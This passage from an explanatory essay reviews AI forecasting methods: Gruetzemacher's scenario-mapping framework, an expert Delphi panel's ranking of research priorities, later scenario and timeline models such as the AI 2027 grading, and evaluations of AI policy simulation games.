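JDM is central to the holistic framework. Suppose a nonprofit runs the whole process over a year. Its forecasters start by gathering indicators, interviewing experts, running a survey, and mining papers and patents for signs of progress. Gruetzemacher considers these inputs more or less essential for a reasonable result. If the nonprofit has enough money, it can add a Delphi panel, a prediction market, superforecasters, or the AGI version of SNM.

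The forecasters condense all this into a map with dates, which goes to the nonprofit's planners. The map covers only technology, so the planners add economic, political and social factors, which they can do without AI experts. They write three or four narrative scenarios in the style Shell made famous. These are easy for officials to understand and suitable for publication.

After distillation, planners can also use List's original form of SNM, modified to incorporate the technology map, to explore the consequences, including finer details that may be too sensitive to publish. SNM can therefore be used twice in the cycle, because the AGI version helps forecasters map technologies before distillation. Gruetzemacher also suggests a role-playing game for training and for refining the scenarios.

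The forecasters also use the experts' comments to prepare for the next round. If several experts said that an indicator was no longer informative, or that a node contained two technologies, the forecasters change their indicators and targets. Gruetzemacher thought a yearly cycle might be realistic, because experts would tire of anything more frequent. The forecasters use the previous year's map as an input to the new one.

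### What he demonstrated

The 2019 paper only described JDM and the framework. In his dissertation the following year, Gruetzemacher demonstrated two new scenario mapping techniques he had developed, alongside more established methods. The participants included leading experts on particular branches of AI. He believed this was the first demonstration of a holistic forecasting framework in any field.

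Two of the techniques produced forecasts, while the expert panel used the Delphi technique to generate questions that could later serve as targets for prediction markets or tournaments. So the dissertation is good evidence that one researcher can persuade experts to take part and get usable material from them. Nobody can judge the accuracy of long-range forecasts from 2020 until more of their dates have passed.

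### Objections and replies

Gruetzemacher acknowledged that the framework needs a great deal of expert time. He thought it would be extreme to reject the method for that reason, and suggested that a well-funded nonprofit could pay experts, that companies could ask their own employees, or that organizers could attach a workshop to an annual conference and cover the extra lodging. He also proposed that early-career forecasters do most of the work, with senior ones as advisers. These are sensible ways to get that time, but they don't show that the results are worth more than those of a cheaper survey.

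The results also depend on which experts the team invites. Given the gap between conferences in the 2018 survey, two teams that invited different experts could produce very different maps. Gruetzemacher warned that a single organization's experts might be biased, but he also thought forecasters might sometimes want a biased sample, weighted toward people who work on the most relevant systems. JDM adds another source of variation, because the facilitators choose what each expert sees and combine the answers themselves. Two teams could check for this by distilling the same material separately and comparing their maps.

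To test accuracy, he proposed a pilot with forecasts that could be checked within one to three years, followed by a full version if the pilot went well. The pilot would be a useful test of the first-order nodes, but those forecasts come from existing methods such as Delphi panels and prediction markets. JDM adds the links from those nodes to later technologies, and a team could pass the pilot even if its links were wrong, because most of them couldn't be checked until long after it ended.

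He added that if the framework proved no more accurate than existing methods, evaluators would have to consider its benefits for planning. That is fair, since a planner may learn a lot from a scenario map even if its dates are inaccurate. But evaluators would need to decide in advance what counts as a benefit, because otherwise any result could be used to justify the framework.

### Later maps and scenarios

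In the research agenda, Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited others to create variations on the framework or try entirely new methods. Several groups have since worked on similar problems, though not necessarily in response.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project also built a graph, but its nodes are mainly hypotheses in the debate about catastrophic risk, such as whether AI progress will be sudden. Readers can use it to find the disagreements that lead people to different conclusions about risk, whereas a JDM map would help them find the technologies that most affect a date.

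McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) addressed the problem of links more directly in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 forecasting questions about AI risk, arranged in simplified Bayesian networks. Each node in a Bayesian network has a probability for every combination of outcomes of the nodes that lead to it. An expert who thinks B has an 80% chance if A occurs can enter that probability directly, which is clearer than giving an arrow a general weight for its strength.

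The Centre for Future Generations used a different method for its 2025 scenarios. Its team began with 25 factors that could affect important decisions and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. These questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten typical scenarios, with feedback from outside experts.

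This approach has no arrows, and the team chose factors that were as causally independent as possible. But it reintroduced some dependence when it discarded combinations. For instance, it ruled out an escalating AI race between the US and China without automated AI research, on the assumption that AI wouldn't otherwise become a high enough security priority. This rule alone removes 128 of the 512 combinations, or a quarter of the possible futures. In a JDM map, the same assumption would be a weighted arrow, and an expert who doubted it could lower the weight without removing any futures.

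The finished scenarios are dated narratives. In one from the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, businesses adopt AI slowly and private funding for huge training facilities dries up. Economic developments like these would enter Gruetzemacher's framework only at the planning stage. The Centre's team didn't attach probabilities, and it left out futures in which powerful open-weight models cause no large-scale misuse, which it considered plausible but less relevant to policy. Readers therefore can't treat the share of scenarios that end badly as an estimate of risk. The nine questions are quite precise, though. One is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed to binding limits on AI development. That would be much easier to score than a node for "natural language understanding".

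## What did his expert panel say AI forecasters should work on, and what has been done?

For their research agenda, Gruetzemacher and colleagues used the Delphi technique to ask a panel of experts what AI forecasting researchers should work on. The panel ranked research topics and didn't forecast AI itself. Its top priority was finding good ways to check forecasts.

### How the panel worked

The team invited 32 people, most with experience in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting. Fifteen took part: five academics, four people from industry, four from nonprofits and two from government. In the first round they answered four open questions about whether forecasting AI progress is or could be a well-defined research topic, which questions researchers should prioritize, which methods they should use, and which important topics they neglect.

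Four facilitators merged the answers into lists of questions and methods. Panelists could then discuss the lists anonymously in a shared document, but they made only two minor comments. Finally, 12 of the 15 panelists scored 38 questions and 29 methods from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

Panelists scored each item only once, so nobody had to reconsider an unusual score, as they would in a typical Delphi study. The result is closer to a small survey than to a consensus.

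### What the panel ranked highest

These are mean scores for some of the questions, including the three that the panel considered most important:

| Question | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| How can we best validate forecasts of AI progress? | 4.62 | 3.84 |
| How can forecasts inform decision makers and lead to suitable measures? | 4.54 | 3.34 |
| Which targets matter for practical, near-term decisions? | 4.48 | 3.83 |
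| What are the most plausible paths to transformative AI technologies? | 4.20 | 2.83 |
| How effective are existing methods, such as prediction markets? | 4.14 | 4.02 |
| How effective can long-term forecasting be? | 4.10 | 2.13 |
| How should forecasters aggregate and report metrics? | 4.09 | 4.31 |

Long-term forecasting, which the agenda defines as forecasting more than five years ahead, got the lowest feasibility score of all 38 questions. Researchers have to wait years for results, and most old forecasts were too vague to score. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left open whether near-term progress could be used to test a long-term forecast before its date arrives.

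Gruetzemacher's scenario maps are an attempt to answer the question about plausible paths. The panel considered this question important but scored it below average for feasibility.

For methods, the number of panelists who gave an importance score varied a lot:

| Method | Importance | Feasibility | Importance scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid methods | 4.52 | 3.78 | 6 |
| Identifying clear forecasting targets | 4.29 | 3.67 | 7 |
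| In-depth analysis of specific questions | 4.19 | 4.17 | 8 |
| Extrapolation | 4.07 | 4.40 | 6 |
| Delphi technique | 3.69 | 4.29 | 7 |
| Prediction markets | 3.18 | 3.71 | 8 |
| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 3.93 | 8 |
| Simulation and role-playing games | 2.91 | 4.38 | 9 |

Few panelists suggested hybrid methods in the first round, when about 60% of the suggestions were for statistical methods and only 15% for hybrid ones. The panel thought games were easy to run but not very important.

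### How reliable the ranking is

Panelists could skip items, and most did. Questions got between seven and eleven scores, and some methods got only two. The standard error of the top question's importance score is about 0.26 (a standard deviation of 0.74 divided by the square root of 8). Its lead over the third question is only 0.14, so the order of the top three means very little. The feasibility gap between validation and long-term forecasting is much more reliable, at 1.71 points, or about four times its standard error if the two sets of scores were independent.

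Wording also affected the panelists' scores. They gave one of the two lowest importance scores to developing a broader discipline for measuring AI progress, similar to psychometrics. But among the methods, they gave the third-highest score to combining benchmarks into metrics for comparison with humans, which the team thought was much the same idea.

The team mistakenly left the question "What are the most important forecasting targets?" off the scoring sheet. It was listed first in the first group, and the groups were ordered mainly by how many answers related to each, so the question could easily have ranked near the top.

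The preprint also contradicts itself. Its text describes validation as the most feasible question, but its table ranks validation eighth and aggregating metrics first. For hybrid methods, the table lists six importance scores and five feasibility scores, while a footnote reports only two responses. The footnote must be wrong about importance, because two scores with the reported mean of 4.52 and standard deviation of 0.83 would have to include one of about 5.1, and the scale ends at 5.

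The panel wasn't a random sample of the field. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues announced the agenda on the forum LessWrong, they said most of the panelists belonged to that community. Five of the 15 hadn't published on the topic but were helping to develop forecasting platforms such as prediction markets. All the invitees who declined had published on it. One might expect a panel with this makeup to give markets and tournaments higher scores, so the low scores it gave them are a little more convincing.

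Gruetzemacher had already proposed a hybrid framework, and he helped summarize the first-round answers. The panel set the scores, but he and his coauthors decided how to interpret them. They doubted the low scores for judgmental methods, partly because the psychologist Philip Tetlock, a prominent critic of expert judgment, had come to see value in it for AI. They cited Gruetzemacher's framework in support of the high score for hybrid methods, though they noted that few people had scored those methods.

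In the abstract of the journal version, Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the same main priorities: validation, making forecasts useful for action, and the quality of performance metrics. They changed their description of the agenda from an "objective" overview of the field in the preprint to a "balanced" one.

### Projects they proposed

The team turned the rankings into projects that other researchers could start on. One was to forecast the best score by a given date on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, from the size of the largest trained model and the size of the largest cleaned dataset. This would test whether forecasters do better when they break a target into parts.

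Another suggestion was to run a Delphi study with PhD students in AI, using questions already posted on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Once the outcomes were known, researchers could see whether the Delphi study or Metaculus had forecast better. The team suggested students because there were so few AI forecasting experts that clumsy studies might tire them out and discourage them from taking part again.

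They also proposed asking officials and executives which past forecasting targets would have helped them. A target can be clear without being useful for any decision, and forecasters aren't necessarily the best judges of which targets are useful.

### Scoring recent forecasts

By 2026, enough short-range AI forecasts had resolved for people to start checking them. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts by several groups, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

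Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

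Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says there haven't been any.

The Brier score is a common way to score a probability. It is $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027, which scores $(0.07-1)^2 \approx 0.86$. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. A single bad score doesn't prove that a forecaster is poorly calibrated, because events with a 7% chance should happen 7% of the time. Researchers need many forecasts to judge calibration, preferably on unrelated events.

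The main limitation of this evidence is that FrontierMath scores, coding scores and AI companies' revenue all depend on how quickly the same few models improve. If progress is faster than expected, forecasters will be wrong about all of them at once, so a dozen misses may be little more evidence than one. Still, the results suggest that people who forecast geopolitics well won't necessarily forecast AI well.

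Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. The faster trend continued, and he attributes many of his errors to this choice. Respondents to the 2018 survey had made the opposite mistake by expecting an unusually fast trend in training compute to last. Extrapolation can work very well, as the panel thought, but forecasters still have to judge which trend to extend.

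### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their group's predictions for 2025 with what happened. They estimated that, on the quantitative predictions, events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

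Individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it only reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The overall grade also depends on how one combines the results. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories of predictions gives 75%.

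One prediction has two different grades because the graph the group published contained an error. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 104% of the pace in the group's April 2025 model, but only 66% of the pace in the graph.

Lifland and Kokotajlo then used the grade to adjust the rest of the scenario. The start of 2027 is about 1.7 years after April 2025, which becomes 2.6 years at 65% of the pace. This moves the start of the takeoff to late 2027 and its end to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

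This is a direct attempt to use near-term results to test a longer forecast, a problem Gruetzemacher and colleagues had left open. But it assumes that progress will keep the same pace relative to the scenario. The most important claim in *AI 2027* is that progress will accelerate once AI does much of the research, and results from 2025 provide little evidence about that.

### A hybrid model in practice

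In December 2025, the AI Futures Project also released a model that combines data with judgment. One milestone the model forecasts is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The original version relied on METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete. These measurements supplied the trend, but the forecasters had to judge how long a task an Automated Coder would have to manage. The model used that length to estimate how much "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, a developer would need. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that Kokotajlo lowered the required length in April 2026 from three years of human work to one because a new model had impressed him. If the length of task AI can complete doubles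 every four months, as he estimated at the time, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

By August, the group had added two other methods, one based on revenue and one based on "coding uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a simple version of the uplift method. It assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2x, that the excess over one was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20x. The waiting time is then

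$$5 \times \log_2\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right) \approx 21 \text{ months},$$

which points to May 2028. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported 4x in an internal survey. Starting from 1.2x would add about a year.

Each author then weighted the three methods and made an overall forecast. Their median dates were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. The dates by which they gave a 90% chance of arrival varied far more, from April 2030 to October 2070. The model makes it easier to see which assumptions they disagree about, but it doesn't show which are right.

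In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used a METR report to estimate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of this. They concluded that the acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in August they had estimated that overall progress was at only 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

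They kept the model but discarded simulated futures that didn't match the new estimate. In the remaining ones, the median date for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Filtering the simulations is reasonable if the model's structure is right and its settings were wrong, but a surprise this large also casts doubt on the structure. The estimate could also be wrong, since METR considered anything from 1.3x to 3x plausible for the total speedup and only guessed at AI's share of it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion.

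The panel's favorite type of method is now in use, but its high score for importance does not measure its accuracy. There is also no good evidence that the agenda led to any of this work. A later paper, *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, cites the agenda, but only for the general point that governing AI requires tracking its progress.

Judgment may also be getting much cheaper. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, but Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. It is less clear how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A forecaster would need to answer such questions to estimate the links in Gruetzemacher's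 maps.

### What the simulation games add

Gruetzemacher has spent much of his time since the agenda on games, a method the panel considered unimportant. His paper with colleagues on Intelligence Rising cites the agenda as evidence that games are among the most feasible methods, but doesn't mention the panel's 2.91 rating for their importance.

In a typical early version, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI technologies, without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then decides what happens. Players can try almost anything, including nationalizing a company, and can keep some moves secret. The later online version defines how one team can win and how everyone can lose.

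The three senior facilitators drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Each listed their main insights, then they grouped them in a session led by a colleague who hadn't run any games. They concluded that AI could destabilize society well before it became radically transformative, that a few companies and states had most of the power to steer it, and that governments were usually reacting to the previous generation of AI. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust.

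Some of these findings were built into the rules, which the designers wrote so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. It is more informative that government players usually failed to get ahead even after companies had done this several times in the same game. But most players weren't officials, and many were already interested in AI risk. The facilitators also designed the game and wrote the paper, and they filled in their record forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

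A game can show how people respond to one another, which is difficult to do with a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives an international agreement on AI a 30% chance by 2030. A minister can't learn from that number what a rival might do after signing, or how a company might get around the terms. In a game, other people are trying to win, and they may find a response the minister hadn't considered. But if agreements collapsed in 30 of 43 games, that wouldn't mean real ones had a 70% chance of collapsing, because the rate in the games would depend on the rules, the players and the facilitator.

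Games may therefore be more useful for the panel's second priority, informing decision makers, than for forecasting. To test this, researchers would have to check whether players make better decisions after playing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they have evaluated the game's effect on participants and will report the results separately.
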